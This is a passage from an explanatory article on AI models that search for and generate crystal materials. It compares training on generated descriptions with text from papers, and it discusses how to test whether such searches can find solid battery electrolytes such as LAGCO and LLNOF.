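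A filter's results also depend on the accuracy of the stored values. Zhang and Chen grouped entries from different databases by composition and found that band gaps differed by more than 0.5 electronvolts in 31.6 percent of the groups with at least two values. Some of these entries were different crystals with the same formula, but the figure was still 23.6 percent among those with the same space group. Four entries for silica had gaps of 0, 4.6, 5.5 and 5.5 electronvolts. A filter for narrow gaps could accept the first, depending on how it treats zero, and would reject the other three.

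Filters and embeddings work best together. In the earlier example, suppose a filter cuts the 40,000 structures to 2,000 and keeps 45 of the 50 suitable ones. If the similarity search has the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, it returns 36 suitable structures and about 196 unsuitable ones, raising the suitable share from 1 percent to about 16 percent. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the structures that pass the filter resemble one another more and are harder to tell apart.

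It is better to rank materials with missing values, such as an uncalculated band gap, in a separate list and then calculate the values for the first few. Treating a missing band gap as zero would label the material a metal, and dropping these materials would lose the ones that only an embedding search could find.

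## Whether generated descriptions teach more than published papers

According to Winn, the CLaC team compared two versions of the model, one trained on AI-generated descriptions and the other on text from papers alone. Only the first learned to align structures with text.

Ju Li told Winn that the team generated narratives because it wanted a model that "works broadly across materials". He added that models trained on the narratives were "better at predicting the function", which is a bigger claim than that they can match descriptions to crystal structures.

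Winn gives no scores for either version. He also doesn't say how many papers the second version learned from, or how the team matched the papers' text to particular crystals and measured alignment. These details matter because another group got a similar model to learn from papers.

### What CLaSP learned from papers

Suzuki and colleagues built CLaSP from the Crystallography Open Database, which records the paper behind each structure. They collected 512,312 structures with publication records and kept 406,048 after dropping the largest. They used a random 80 percent for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

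CLaSP first learned to match 324,838 structures with the titles of their papers. For a second round of training, the researchers used Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, to turn titles and abstracts into as many as ten keywords per structure, such as "narrow bandgap". They could find abstracts for only 28 percent of the original entries, so this round used 80,813 structures. Generating the keywords took 36 hours on eight graphics processors, more than twice as long as training CLaSP.

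The test used six keywords and 40,604 structures whose titles the model didn't receive. A structure counted as correct if its title contained the keyword or a variant, such as "superconductivity" for "superconductor". A random ranking would have a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Keyword | Matching titles in training | Correct structures in test | ROC-AUC after titles | ROC-AUC after keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
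| Ferromagnetic | 1,241 | 165 | 0.428 | 0.567 |
| Ferroelectric | 746 | 95 | 0.581 | 0.710 |
| Semiconductor | 719 | 90 | 0.738 | 0.829 |
| Superconductor | 465 | 56 | 0.943 | 0.918 |
| Electroluminescence | 217 | 24 | 0.811 | 0.809 |
| Thermoelectric | 161 | 20 | 0.771 | 0.850 |
| Average | | | 0.712 | 0.780 |

The model therefore learned some real connections between structure and function from paper titles alone. Some of the scores are imprecise because few structures counted as correct. By a standard approximation, the uncertainty is about 0.02 for "superconductor" and 0.06 for "thermoelectric", so the small drop for superconductors may be due to chance.

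The random split may have made the test too easy. Suzuki and colleagues divided the data by structure, not by paper, and crystallography papers often report several related crystals. A test structure could therefore be closely related to a training structure with the same title. Putting all the structures from a paper in the same set would prevent this.

The researchers also tested one of their earlier models, which had learned from structures and X-ray diffraction patterns without text. It did worse than CLaSP on the same keywords. But it had no text encoder, so they replaced each keyword with the average embedding of the training structures whose titles contained it. An average can represent a varied group badly, so this is a weak test of what text adds.

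It is also unclear why the keywords helped. They added information from abstracts, put it into short phrases and made the training text resemble the test queries. Suzuki and colleagues didn't train a version on the abstracts themselves, which would have shown how much the rewriting contributed.

### What titles leave out

"Ferromagnetic" had the most training examples and the worst score. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that this is because titles highlight what is interesting about a material instead of describing it fully. If a crystal is a superconductor, the title usually says so. But many common iron-based materials are ferromagnetic, so authors often leave that out of the title. They may leave out "semiconductor" for the same reason.

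*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) describes the same habit in photo captions, where people who post a picture seldom restate what anyone can see in it.

The test labels have the same gap, because they also come from titles. If CLaSP correctly ranks an iron alloy near the top for "ferromagnetic" but the alloy's title doesn't contain the word, the test counts it as an error. Suppose the test set contained 2,000 unlabelled ferromagnetic materials besides the 165 labelled ones. A perfect search would put all 2,165 at the top in random order. Its ROC-AUC would be about 0.975, because the labelled materials would rank above all 38,439 that aren't ferromagnetic and, on average, above half of the 2,000 unlabelled ferromagnetic ones. But on average only one or two of the first 20 results would count as correct.

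Missing labels can therefore make the top of a list look terrible, but they can't explain a ROC-AUC of 0.428. Most of that failure must come from what the model learned. Noisy training text explains only part of it, because a model that had learned nothing about the word would score about 0.5, and with 165 structures chance would rarely lower that to 0.428.

The labels may also wrongly count antiferromagnetic materials as ferromagnetic, because "antiferromagnetic" contains the word "ferromagnetic" and Suzuki and colleagues don't mention excluding it. In antiferromagnetic materials, neighbouring atomic magnets point in opposite directions and cancel out.

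### How both findings could be right

Text from papers can work, as CLaSP shows, but it failed in MIT's comparison. Several differences between the two studies could explain this, though Winn's account is too brief to show which ones matter.

One possible factor is the amount of data. Santurkar and colleagues compared image models that learned from captions with similar models that learned only from images. With too little data, captions made the results worse. They began to help at about 50,000 images when people had written them to careful instructions, but only at about 500,000 when they were titles from the photo site Flickr. The thresholds will be different for crystals, but loosely related text probably needs more examples there too. CLaSP had almost 325,000 examples. If the CLaC team started from computed databases, where many crystals have no paper, its set of paper texts could have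 been much smaller.

The link between text and structure may also have been weaker. In the Crystallography Open Database, each structure comes with the paper that reported it. A team that instead searched papers for a chemical formula could easily attach a paragraph about diamond to the structure of graphite. Contrastive training would treat this as a correct pair.

Published text may be too short or too long for a model to learn much from it. In *MolTextNet*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the median description in a collection of about 300,000 molecules was 13 words long. One entry gave only a plant in which the compound occurs, and nearly half were similarly uninformative. A full paper contains thousands of words, many about methods or other materials, and an encoder with a 512-token limit might not get past the introduction. CLaSP avoided this problem by using titles and keywords.

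Generated text can include more of the information a model needs. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) reports that generated image captions mentioned about 20 times as many of the test categories as the original captions, and suggests this as a likely reason the generated captions worked better.

Generated text is also more uniform. Santurkar and colleagues made artificial captions from lists of the objects in each image. Models trained on captions that named every object, always with the same word, averaged 59.2 percent accuracy on other image tasks. Leaving out some objects lowered this to 57.7 percent, and varying the words as well lowered it to 56.6 percent. The narratives that Yang Jeong Park's team released in 2024 cover similar properties in a similar order, whereas every paper has its own emphasis and vocabulary.

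The same study contains the closest parallel to MIT's result. The researchers took 100,000 images from each of two web collections and replaced the captions with machine-written ones. Models trained on the new captions did at least as well as those trained on the carefully captioned images, although the web images hadn't changed.

### Different tests of success

The biggest difference may be in how the two studies measured learning. Winn's wording suggests that the CLaC team tested whether each version could match a structure with its own text. That is much harder than CLaSP's test, which was to rank suitable materials above unsuitable ones. A model could score 0.71 on CLaSP's test and still almost never pick a structure's exact title from thousands. CLaSP, which was trained on titles, might therefore have failed MIT's test, and MIT's paper-trained version might have passed CLaSP's.

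Generated descriptions also have an advantage in a matching test. Because the 2024 narratives derive mostly from the structure, a good encoder can in principle recover most of what they contain. A paper's title depends partly on what its authors found interesting, which no encoder could infer from atomic positions. Yang and colleagues reported a near-perfect matching score for MatBind, also using texts derived entirely from the structures. If the CLaC team instead tested both versions on generated descriptions, the paper-trained version was at a further disadvantage because it had not been trained on that style of text.

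*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes training on video captions written by a language model. Compared with users' own captions, they greatly improved search but made the model worse at classifying videos. The researchers suspected that repetitive phrasing was the cause and had another language model rewrite the captions. Because a gain on one task may not carry over to another, Li's claim about predicting function needs its own test, even if the narratives clearly improved alignment.

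### Where the facts come from

CLaSP's keywords were also machine-written, but they were based on real papers. Comparing generated text with published text therefore combines the question of who wrote the words with the question of where the facts came from.

Winn reports that CLaC's descriptions draw on papers as well as databases. If so, the version trained on them may have had everything useful in the papers and the calculated values too. Its success would then show that more information helps, not that generated text is better than published text.

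*BioCAP*, a study of plants and animals, comes closer to separating the two questions. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on photographs labelled with species names, then added different kinds of captions. The table gives the percentage of photographs the model assigned to the right species, and how often the right caption or photograph appeared in the first ten search results.

| Captions added | Right species | Caption found from photo | Photo found from caption |
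|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 30.5 | 31.2 |
| Sentence from Wikipedia | 30.0 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Generated, simple prompt | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.2 |
| Generated, prompt asks for traits | 30.8 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Generated, with traits, examples and Wikipedia | 33.8 | 54.7 | 54.3 |

Captions from the simple prompt were worse than no captions, because the language model got details wrong. For example, it described an orchid with insect-like flowers as a bug on a stick. Wikipedia's text was reliable but described the species in general, so it helped with searching but not identification. The best captions came from a language model given the photograph, relevant facts from Wikipedia and examples of good descriptions.

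A crystal narrative written the same way would use the structure, the calculated values and the abstract of the paper that reported the material, if there is one. The 2024 narratives fall in between, since their numbers are based on database values but their suggested uses are not.

### The case for papers

Papers contain facts that standard database calculations don't provide, such as what researchers measured, how they made a sample and sometimes what went wrong. For example, calculated values like the band gap and formation energy don't show whether a crystal is a superconductor, so a narrative based on them could mention superconductivity only if the language model added it from its training data or by guesswork. CLaSP reached 0.943 on the superconductivity keyword from titles alone.

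Papers also describe processing, which can change a material's behaviour without changing its ideal crystal structure. A crystal encoder receives only that structure, so processing details are more useful for advising a researcher than for aligning embeddings.

However, the papers' coverage is poor, partly because researchers prefer certain materials and partly because more than 80 percent of the entries in CLaSP's dataset come from a small group of journals, mostly in crystallography and chemistry. Suzuki and colleagues suggest adding full papers, Wikipedia entries and the sentences in which later papers cite a structure. Those sentences could be especially useful because a later author may mention a property that the original title left out.

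### The case for generated descriptions

A language model can describe a crystal that nobody has written about. It can also include obvious facts in every description, which paper titles don't always include. For example, if the database has a band gap for every material, every description can give it, whether or not anyone would find it interesting.

Park and colleagues write that even an expert would probably have to search the web for a compound such as Li₄Mn₅Ni(PO₄)₆, and could spend hours or days reading without finding the answer. A paragraph of basic facts would be enough for a first look.

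Describing neglected materials directly also seems to work better than relying on a model to generalise from popular ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with species that have no usable description on Wikipedia. When only the other species had captions, accuracy on these species rose from 43.5 to 46.6 percent, so some knowledge carried over. Accuracy rose to 48.8 percent when every species had captions.

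Generated narratives repeat the errors in their inputs, and their suggested uses for a material can go out of date. Park and colleagues put the cutoff for ChatGPT's training text at September 2021, so GPT-3.5 couldn't have suggested an application discovered after that.

Stricter instructions can reduce the guessing. Zhu and colleagues generated descriptions for about 2.5 million molecules from a database that includes 21 million measurements of biological activity. They told the language model to describe only the data, ignore missing values and avoid speculative links. They also regenerated any text with the wrong compound name or structure code. The same rules would have prevented many of the errors in the crystal narratives, but would also have removed most of the suggested uses, which people are likely to search for.

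A dataset can combine existing and generated text. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) describes keeping web captions that fit their images and generating new ones for images whose captions fit badly. This kept errors low without losing as much variety as discarding those images would. The equivalent for crystals would be to use text from papers where it is informative about a structure and generated descriptions everywhere else.

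### A fairer comparison

To find out why generated descriptions did better, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could train the same model on five datasets:

| Dataset | Crystals | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 with papers | Original abstracts |
| B | The same 50,000 | Narratives written from the abstracts |
| C | The same 50,000 | Narratives written from calculated values |
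| D | 50,000 chosen at random from computed databases | Narratives written from calculated values |
| E | 1 million chosen at random from computed databases | Narratives written from calculated values |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of the wording, B with C the effect of the facts, C with D the effect of coverage, and D with E the effect of quantity. Training a sixth model on both the abstracts and the calculated values would show whether they work better together.

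Suzuki and colleagues found abstracts for 141,311 structures, so the first three datasets look feasible. The calculations are the main obstacle because many of these crystals have large or disordered cells.

Zhu and colleagues did part of this for molecules by cutting their generated dataset to 50,000 and 300,000 entries and comparing it with two smaller collections of existing text. This roughly controlled for quantity, but the datasets contained different molecules, so coverage and content could both have affected the results.

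All the models would need the same encoders, text limit and amount of training, because small differences in setup can easily hide the effect of the text. In one of Santurkar and colleagues' experiments, adding captions raised average accuracy from 56.0 to 57.5 percent, but replacing the image alterations they had matched across models with CLIP's usual ones lowered it by 10 percent.

The hardest part would be deciding where the test's correct answers come from. Labels from paper titles would favour the models trained on papers, and labels from the database values used in the narratives would favour the models trained on narratives. Measured properties would be more neutral, but they exist mainly for well-studied materials. One solution is to test little-studied crystals on a calculated property that none of the training texts mention. Stiffness would be a good choice, because few database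 entries include elastic constants and researchers could calculate more.

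## The search for solid battery electrolytes

The team used CLaC to search for materials suited to the electrolyte of a solid-state lithium-ion battery. Winn reports that the top results included some materials that others had independently identified as promising. He doesn't name them, say how many there were or say how far down the list the team looked. He presents the result as an example of CLaC doing better than models trained only on text, but he doesn't report what a text-only model returned for the same request.

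### What a solid electrolyte must do

In a battery, the electrolyte carries lithium ions between the electrodes, while electrons travel through the device that the battery powers. According to Nagoya University's *Potential material for safer Li-ion batteries achieves record-high conductivity*, today's electrolytes are flammable liquids, which can cause a catastrophic fire if the battery is damaged. A solid electrolyte would reduce that risk.

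Above all, the solid must conduct lithium ions. Researchers give conductivity in millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) and usually aim for about 1 or more at room temperature. The resistance of one square centimetre of electrolyte is

R = d / σ

where d is the thickness and σ is the conductivity. LAGCO, an oxychloride (a compound with both oxygen and chlorine) that Chinese researchers reported in 2026, conducts 0.822 mS/cm at 25 °C, according to the *China Science Daily* reporter 朱 (2026), in *科学家开发出晶态-非晶异质结构氧氯化物固态电解质*. A layer 50 micrometres thick would have a resistance of about 6 ohms, so a current of 5 milliamperes would cost the battery only 0.03 volts. With a thousandth of the conductivity, the loss would be 30 volts, far more than a lithium-ion cell can supply.

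Lithium ions move through a solid by hopping between sites, and each hop has to get over an energy barrier, Eₐ. The conductivity depends on the barrier roughly as

σ ∝ exp(−Eₐ / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 25 °C, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV), so raising the barrier by just 0.1 eV cuts the conductivity by a factor of about 50. Two crystals that look much alike can therefore conduct very differently.

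The solid must also block electrons, which would otherwise drain the battery from the inside. LAGCO conducts electrons about 300,000 times less well than it conducts lithium ions, but by a simple estimate it still conducts them too well. With a steady 3.7 volts across it, a 50-micrometre layer of LAGCO on its own would leak away the charge of the researchers' test cell in about a month.

A material that is stable by itself can also break down against the electrodes, because the negative electrode readily gives up electrons and the positive one readily takes them. Halide electrolytes, the class that includes chlorides, have been held back because they break down when they gain electrons, according to *Oxygen-tuned aluminum-based halide solid electrolytes* (2025). Zirconium oxychlorides, for example, are incompatible with lithium metal, so batteries that used them needed an extra layer of flammable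 sulfide. 陈 (2026) reports in *锆基氧氯化物固态电解质实现良好的金属锂相容性* that Ma Cheng's team at the University of Science and Technology of China removed that layer in 2026 by changing the composition. The new cell kept 80 percent of its capacity after 170 cycles with a lithium metal electrode, and after 1,312 cycles with a lithium–silicon one. LAGCO still needs a sulfide layer at the negative electrode.

Finally, manufacturers have to be able to work with the material. They must press it into a thin, dense layer that stays in contact with the electrodes as they swell and shrink. LAGCO is fairly soft, and its resistance levels off at a pressure of about 45 megapascals, compared with about 100 for the commercial electrolyte Li₃InCl₆. Sulfides and chlorides can also give off toxic gases in humid air.

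A crystal structure or an ordinary database entry covers only part of this:

| Requirement | What the entry shows | What needs further simulation or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct lithium ions | Lithium positions, possible empty sites and the width of the gaps between them | The energy barrier and the conductivity |
| Block electrons | The calculated band gap | Leakage through defects and between grains |
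| Survive the electrodes | Stability of the material by itself | Reactions with each electrode and wear over many cycles |
| Be workable | Density, and stiffness for a few materials | Pressing, behaviour in air and cost |

Researchers can use database energies to check whether an electrolyte could react with a lithium metal electrode by adding lithium to the phase diagram. An electrolyte with an energy above hull of zero won't break down by itself, but it may react with lithium metal to form products with a lower total energy. The calculation gives the energy this reaction would release, but not its speed or whether the products would form a film that stops it.

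A database entry also describes one perfect crystal, while most solid electrolytes are made of many small crystals, called grains. Electrical imbalances where grains meet can slow the ions, let electrons leak and encourage dendrites, the spikes of lithium metal that make batteries fail. *Discovery helps explain why solid-state batteries often fail* (Winn, 2026) reports that a team from MIT and the Technical University of Munich changed how it processed an electrolyte to reduce these imbalances. The change can raise the critical current density, the highest current the electrolyte can carry before dendrites short-circuit it, by more than 300 percent. A search based on the ideal crystal structure would score the material the same before and after the change.

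Unless CLaC's training text included measured conductivities from papers, its electrolyte ranking could reflect only how similar a crystal is to materials associated with batteries in that text.

### The 2023 chatbot trial

In 2023, Yang Jeong Park and Ju Li's group also used electrolytes to show why materials science needed new training text. They told GPT-3.5 that it was a great materials scientist and asked it to "recommend potential solid electrolyte materials for the development of new all-solid-state batteries". They asked three times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

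The wording of the answers varied, but the materials hardly did. All three covered the same four families:

- Garnets, with Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂ (LLZO) as the example every time.
- NASICON materials, a family of sodium conductors, with Na₃Zr₂Si₂PO₁₂ every time.
- Sulfides, with Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂ (LGPS) and Li₇P₃S₁₁ every time.
- Perovskite oxides, with different examples in each answer.

Some of the perovskites were poor suggestions. One was LSGM, a lanthanum gallate that contains no lithium or sodium and conducts oxygen ions, so it is suited to fuel cells rather than batteries. All three answers also described sulfides such as LGPS as compatible with lithium metal, although LGPS decomposes on contact with it. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned which names appear near the words "solid electrolyte", but it was unreliable about the requirements for one.

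Park and colleagues took the answers as a sign that chatbots favour "hot materials", whereas a breakthrough might come from a material that few people have studied. They therefore chose to write narratives from computed databases, a plan that CLaC continues.

The trial was very small, with one model, one question and three answers. The wording also encouraged familiar answers, because the request was for materials for new batteries, not for new materials. A human expert might well have begun with LLZO and LGPS. A fairer test would have been to request candidates outside the well-known families and check whether they made chemical sense. Current models can query a materials database instead of relying on memory.

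The trial is still useful for judging CLaC, because GPT-3.5 would have passed the test Winn describes. Nearly everything it listed was already well known, so its top results also included materials that others had identified as promising. If CLaC's successes were LLZO and LGPS, it did no better on this measure than the chatbot its developers wanted to improve on. The result is much more interesting if they were obscure compounds that another group had identified independently.

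### What rediscovery proves

Rediscovering known electrolytes is some evidence that the model learned something useful. A model that hadn't would be unlikely to place several good electrolytes near the top of a list drawn from a large database. How unlikely depends on the length of the list and on what a much simpler search would find.

Suppose a database has 100,000 structures, of which 10,000 contain lithium, and researchers have called 200 of those promising electrolytes. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A simple filter could keep only the lithium compounds. A stricter one could also require a wide band gap and a low energy above hull, which might leave 2,000 structures, including 160 of the promising ones. The table shows what happens if someone then picks structures at random from what remains:

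| Picked at random from | Promising share | Average number in first 20 | Chance of at least two in first 20 | Chance of at least two in first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole database | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.07% | 2% |
| Lithium compounds | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 60% |
| Lithium compounds that pass the stricter filter | 8% | 1.6 | 48% | Over 99% |

Finding two promising materials in the first 20 would be remarkable compared with random picks from the whole database, but not compared with random picks that pass the stricter filter. In the first 100, even random picks that pass only the lithium filter would include two more than half the time. The filters are the fairer comparison because a request that mentions lithium-ion batteries could easily lead a model to favour lithium compounds.

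The count can mislead because databases contain many variants of the same compound. If a model has learned that garnets are electrolytes, ten garnets near the top of its ranking are closer to one success than to ten. Counting families instead, or allowing only one entry from each, would avoid this.

It also matters who identified the materials as promising, and how. A high conductivity measured in a laboratory is much stronger evidence than another group's calculations, since two computer searches can produce the same candidates because they started from the same database and share its errors.

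The most serious problem is that the training text may have already identified LLZO as a solid electrolyte. CLaC's narratives cover possible applications, and a language model asked about LLZO's uses would almost certainly mention solid electrolytes. If the training set paired that sentence with LLZO's structure, the search only had to retrieve the pairing. Removing LLZO from the training data wouldn't fix this if a version with a little tantalum remained. The text encoder could also have introduced the association if it had already been trained on papers that discuss these materials by name.

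Recall of this kind has some use, since a search engine ought to find well-known electrolytes. But recalling LLZO or retrieving a close relative of it doesn't show that the model can identify a good conductor nobody has written about. Nordqvist also points out that good retrieval doesn't solve the engineering problems of making a battery safe and durable.

### Testing the search on later discoveries

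Splitting the evidence by date would remove most of these hints. Researchers would train the model only on structures and text from before a cutoff, such as the end of 2021. The language model that writes the narratives and the text encoder would need the same cutoff, because either could otherwise introduce later information. The researchers would then query the model for solid electrolytes and check how highly it ranked materials that laboratories first reported as highly conductive after the cutoff.

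Suppose laboratories reported 30 new conductors after the cutoff, all among the 10,000 lithium compounds already in the database. A random ranking would put about three of them in the first 1,000. If CLaC put 12 there, it would have learned something about conduction beyond the presence of lithium. The test should also include the stricter filter and a network trained to predict conductivity, because either might also find 12.

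The oxyfluoride LLNOF would make a good test case. A team led by Tokyo University of Science reported its high conductivity in 2024, after GPT-3.5's training text ended, so GPT-3.5 couldn't have mentioned it in a narrative. According to Nagoya University, chemists attributed fast conduction in sulfides and chlorides to negative ions whose electron clouds deform easily as lithium passes. The electron clouds of oxygen and fluorine ions don't deform easily, so LLNOF's high conductivity was unexpected. A model that had learned to associate solid electrolytes with sulfides might rank LLNOF low.

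A date split favours models that give high ranks to materials similar to known conductors, because laboratories tend to make such materials. It would also count an excellent conductor as a mistake if nobody had measured it, and most compounds are unmeasured. Simulating ion movement in the top-ranked compounds would help with this second problem, since researchers can calculate the energy barriers to that movement for far more materials than they can make.

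### A blind laboratory test

The most convincing test would be to make and measure the suggested compounds. Researchers could take 20 of CLaC's top suggestions and 20 random compounds that pass the stricter filter, excluding the famous families from both. They would mix the two lists and label the compounds with code numbers, so that the people making and measuring the samples didn't know which list each came from. Otherwise they might spend longer improving a sample they expected to work.

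The team would have to decide in advance what counts as success. It might be a conductivity above 0.1 mS/cm at 25 °C, which is modest but worth following up. Compounds that nobody managed to make would count as failures, because a search that suggests impossible materials wastes laboratory time.

With lists this short, even a good result could leave some doubt. If six of CLaC's 20 compounds succeeded and only one from the other list did, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in CLaC's favour about 5 percent of the time. Doubling both lists would make the result clearer, but each extra compound could mean weeks of work. It would make sense to do the date-split test first and go to the laboratory only if CLaC beat the simple filters.

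### Electrolytes that don't fit the database

A search limited to perfect crystals would miss some good electrolytes, however well it ranked its candidates. One example is LAGCO, whose formula is LiAl₀.₅Ga₀.₅Cl₂.₅O₀.₇₅. By weight, 78.9 percent of it is amorphous, meaning that the atoms have no repeating arrangement that a unit cell could describe. Lithium moves mainly through this amorphous part. The other 21.1 percent consists of tiny crystals, mostly lithium chloride with a little LiAl₀.₅Ga₀.₅Cl₄.

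A crystal database can contain lithium chloride, but that compound conducts ions poorly and would give a misleading impression of LAGCO. The related crystals LiAlCl₄ and LiGaCl₄ are a closer match, but they lack LAGCO's main feature, the disorder caused by adding oxygen. The researchers' modelling suggests that this disorder widens the passages for lithium by about 18 percent compared with those crystals. The test cell kept 86 percent of its capacity after 1,000 cycles, so an electrolyte search ought to be able to find this material.

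LAGCO isn't the only example. *Amorphous aluminum-based oxychloride superionic conductors via cation–oxygen coupled modification* (2026) attributes the low conductivity of crystalline Li₃AlCl₆ to its strongly ordered, densely packed structure. Amorphous electrolytes also have no grain boundaries to slow the ions. A search model could correctly rank crystalline Li₃AlCl₆ low and so lead a researcher away from a chemistry that conducts well when amorphous.

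Crystals can also conduct lithium ions well. The University of Maryland's *New Oxyhalide Electrolyte Breaks Barriers for Solid-State Battery Performance* reports a crystalline lithium oxyhalide that conducts 13.7 mS/cm at room temperature. In August 2026, a Nagoya University group led by Takeshi Yajima published a higher figure in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. The group grew crystals of LLNOF several millimetres across, and the best conducted 16.3 mS/cm at 25 °C, about 20 times as much as LAGCO. Nagoya University's *酸化物系固体電解質として世界最高のリチウムイオン伝導率を単結晶で達成* (2026) calls this the highest bulk conductivity (measured inside the crystal, without grain boundaries) of any oxide or oxyfluoride electrolyte.

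A material's bulk conductivity can be much higher than the conductivity of an ordinary sample. The 2024 sample of LLNOF, made of many grains, had a bulk conductivity of 7.0 mS/cm but only 3.9 mS/cm for the sample as a whole, according to pv magazine's *New electrolyte for safer, more stable solid-state batteries* (2024). Yajima's group measured 12.0 mS/cm in a single crystal of nearly the same composition. The group attributes the earlier samples' lower conductivity to grain boundaries, the samples' density, and the lithium fluoride used to make them, which evaporates easily and makes the exact composition hard to control. A battery maker would need to know which of these values applies, but one database structure could correspond to all three.

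Although LLNOF is a crystal, it is hard to represent in a standard computed database because lithium, lanthanum and empty spaces share one set of sites. Kuwata, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Fast lithium-ion diffusion in pyrochlore-type oxyfluoride Li1.25La0.58Nb2O6F*, include the empty sites in the formula, which for the record crystal gives 69.5 percent lithium, 26.8 percent lanthanum and 3.7 percent empty. In first-principles databases, every site must be either full or empty, and the smallest repeating block of this structure has only four of the shared sites. Three lithium ions and one lanthanum ion are the closest match that balances the electric charges, but they fill all four sites and leave lithium nowhere to move. A much larger cell could include an empty site, but someone would have to build it for that purpose.

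The average structure also leaves out the fluoride movement that seems to make LLNOF conduct lithium ions so quickly. Each fluoride ion lies among four of the shared sites and shifts about 0.32 ångströms towards an empty one. When a lithium ion jumps into that site, it leaves its old site empty, and the fluoride shifts towards the old site instead. Yajima's group argues that this lowers the barrier to lithium movement by getting the fluoride out of the way. The evidence comes from X-ray diffraction, which gives positions averaged over the crystal, so the group inferred the fluoride movement rather than observing it directly. A graph that put each fluoride ion at the centre of its four neighbours would not show this movement.

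Searching by composition avoids the need for a unit cell. AZoM's *Data-Driven Optimization of Amorphous Halide Electrolytes for High-Energy Battery Cells* (2026) describes how researchers at Tianjin University and their collaborators used language models to collect hundreds of records on halide electrolytes from more than 100 papers. They trained a model to predict conductivity from chemical features such as lithium content and charge density, then used it to choose a metal to add to a lithium–tantalum oxychloride. Its predictions favoured aluminium. The team made the compound, LiTa₀.₉Al₀.₁O₀.₅Cl₄.₈, and found that it was amorphous, conducted well and had a lower barrier than the version without aluminium.

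This method starts from a known family, so it is better at improving an electrolyte than at finding an unfamiliar one. Also making some of the lower-ranked versions with these metals would show whether the model had picked the best. But the model learned from measured conductivities, which the narratives released in 2024 lacked, and it could handle a material with no crystal structure to search.

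## From a candidate to a material that can be made

A database search can't succeed if the database contains nothing suitable, but a generator can propose crystals that nobody has entered. There are many of these. Elpasolites, for example, are a family of crystals with the general formula ABC₂D₆. Filling the four kinds of site with different elements from a list of 39 gives 39 × 38 × 37 × 36, or almost two million formulas, all with the same basic arrangement of atoms. That is nearly ten times the number of materials in the Materials Project.

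The disadvantage of a generated crystal is that researchers have to work out its energy and how to make it themselves. A database entry usually includes a calculated energy, and there may be a paper that explains how someone made the material.

### Building chemical rules into a generator

CrysVCD, the MIT project that Ju Li also worked on, tries to avoid spending computing time on chemically impossible crystals. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling*, describe how it works. A small language model first writes a formula, in which each "word" is an element with a particular charge and a number of atoms. A filter then rejects any ionic formula whose charges don't cancel:

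Σ cᵢvᵢ = 0

Here cᵢ is the number of atoms of one kind and vᵢ is the charge on each. The iron oxide Fe₃O₄ passes because the charges on one Fe²⁺, two Fe³⁺ and four O²⁻ add up to 2 + 6 − 8 = 0. NaCl₂ fails because sodium's +1 can't balance two chlorines at −1. A separate language model handles alloys, whose atoms count as uncharged. A diffusion model then arranges the atoms. According to Winn, checking the formula first saves time because writing a formula takes about five steps, while arranging the atoms takes about 1,000.

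The charge rule helped by itself: with the same diffusion model, crystals tended to have lower energies above hull when their formulas came from CrysVCD. The researchers then generated more crystals, labelled them stable or unstable, and trained the model on the labels. This raised the share with stable vibrations from 49 to 68 percent. The vibration test calculates whether atoms that are shifted slightly would swing back or keep moving away. Tuning for low energy put 85 percent of the crystals within 100 meV per atom of the hull.

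However, the labels and the final scores both came from MatterSim, a neural network that estimates the energies and forces in a crystal, so some of the improvement could come from learning MatterSim's mistakes. The charge rule also has exceptions. *MatterGen* cites a finding that only about 40 percent of newly discovered materials are nominally charge-balanced, compared with over 80 percent a century ago.

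Two of CrysVCD's outputs show how generation and retrieval overlap. One is a hexagonal form of germanium carbide (GeC) with a high calculated thermal conductivity. It wasn't in the training data, but it was in the full Materials Project, so a database search could have found it. The other, CoSnO₂, wasn't in the Materials Project.

### Searching one family with a chatbot model

General-purpose language models can also propose materials. In *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators*, Oschinski, Ach and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for elpasolites with a formation energy below −2.26 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Only 3,740 of the nearly two million elpasolite formulas qualify. The model proposed one formula at a time, received its energy from a table, and used the results so far to choose the next. After 5,000 proposals, it had found 3,577 of the qualifying formulas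 on average, or 96 percent, while random guessing would have found nine or ten.

Three specialised generators found 40 to 46 percent of the targets in the same number of attempts. The comparison favours GPT-5.4, because the specialised models got no feedback and couldn't avoid repeating themselves. GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to write all 5,000 formulas at once. This suggests that it learned from the energies as it went and wasn't recalling a list from its training data.

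One simple pattern GPT-5.4 learned is that fluorine occupies the D site in 99.7 percent of the targets. Putting fluorine there and choosing the other three elements at random would raise the hit rate from 0.2 to about 7 percent. GPT-5.4 did ten times better than that, so it must have learned a good deal about the other sites too.

A request for "a new solid electrolyte" is much harder than the elpasolite test, in which the researchers had already chosen the structure and the model only had to pick four elements. The model also got immediate feedback on every guess. There is no comparably fast check for lithium conductivity, which can take a long simulation or an experiment to determine. Oschinski and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fast way to calculate the property, and that a model may keep to familiar chemistry and miss good candidates elsewhere. With an open request,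 nobody would know how many good candidates the model had missed.

The target was also easier to meet than real stability, because a compound with a very negative formation energy could still break up into simpler fluorides. The reference energies also came from a model with faults. According to the table, 262 of the targets contain noble gases, which rarely form compounds. GPT-5.4 began suggesting these only after about 3,100 proposals.

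### Generating a crystal from a written request

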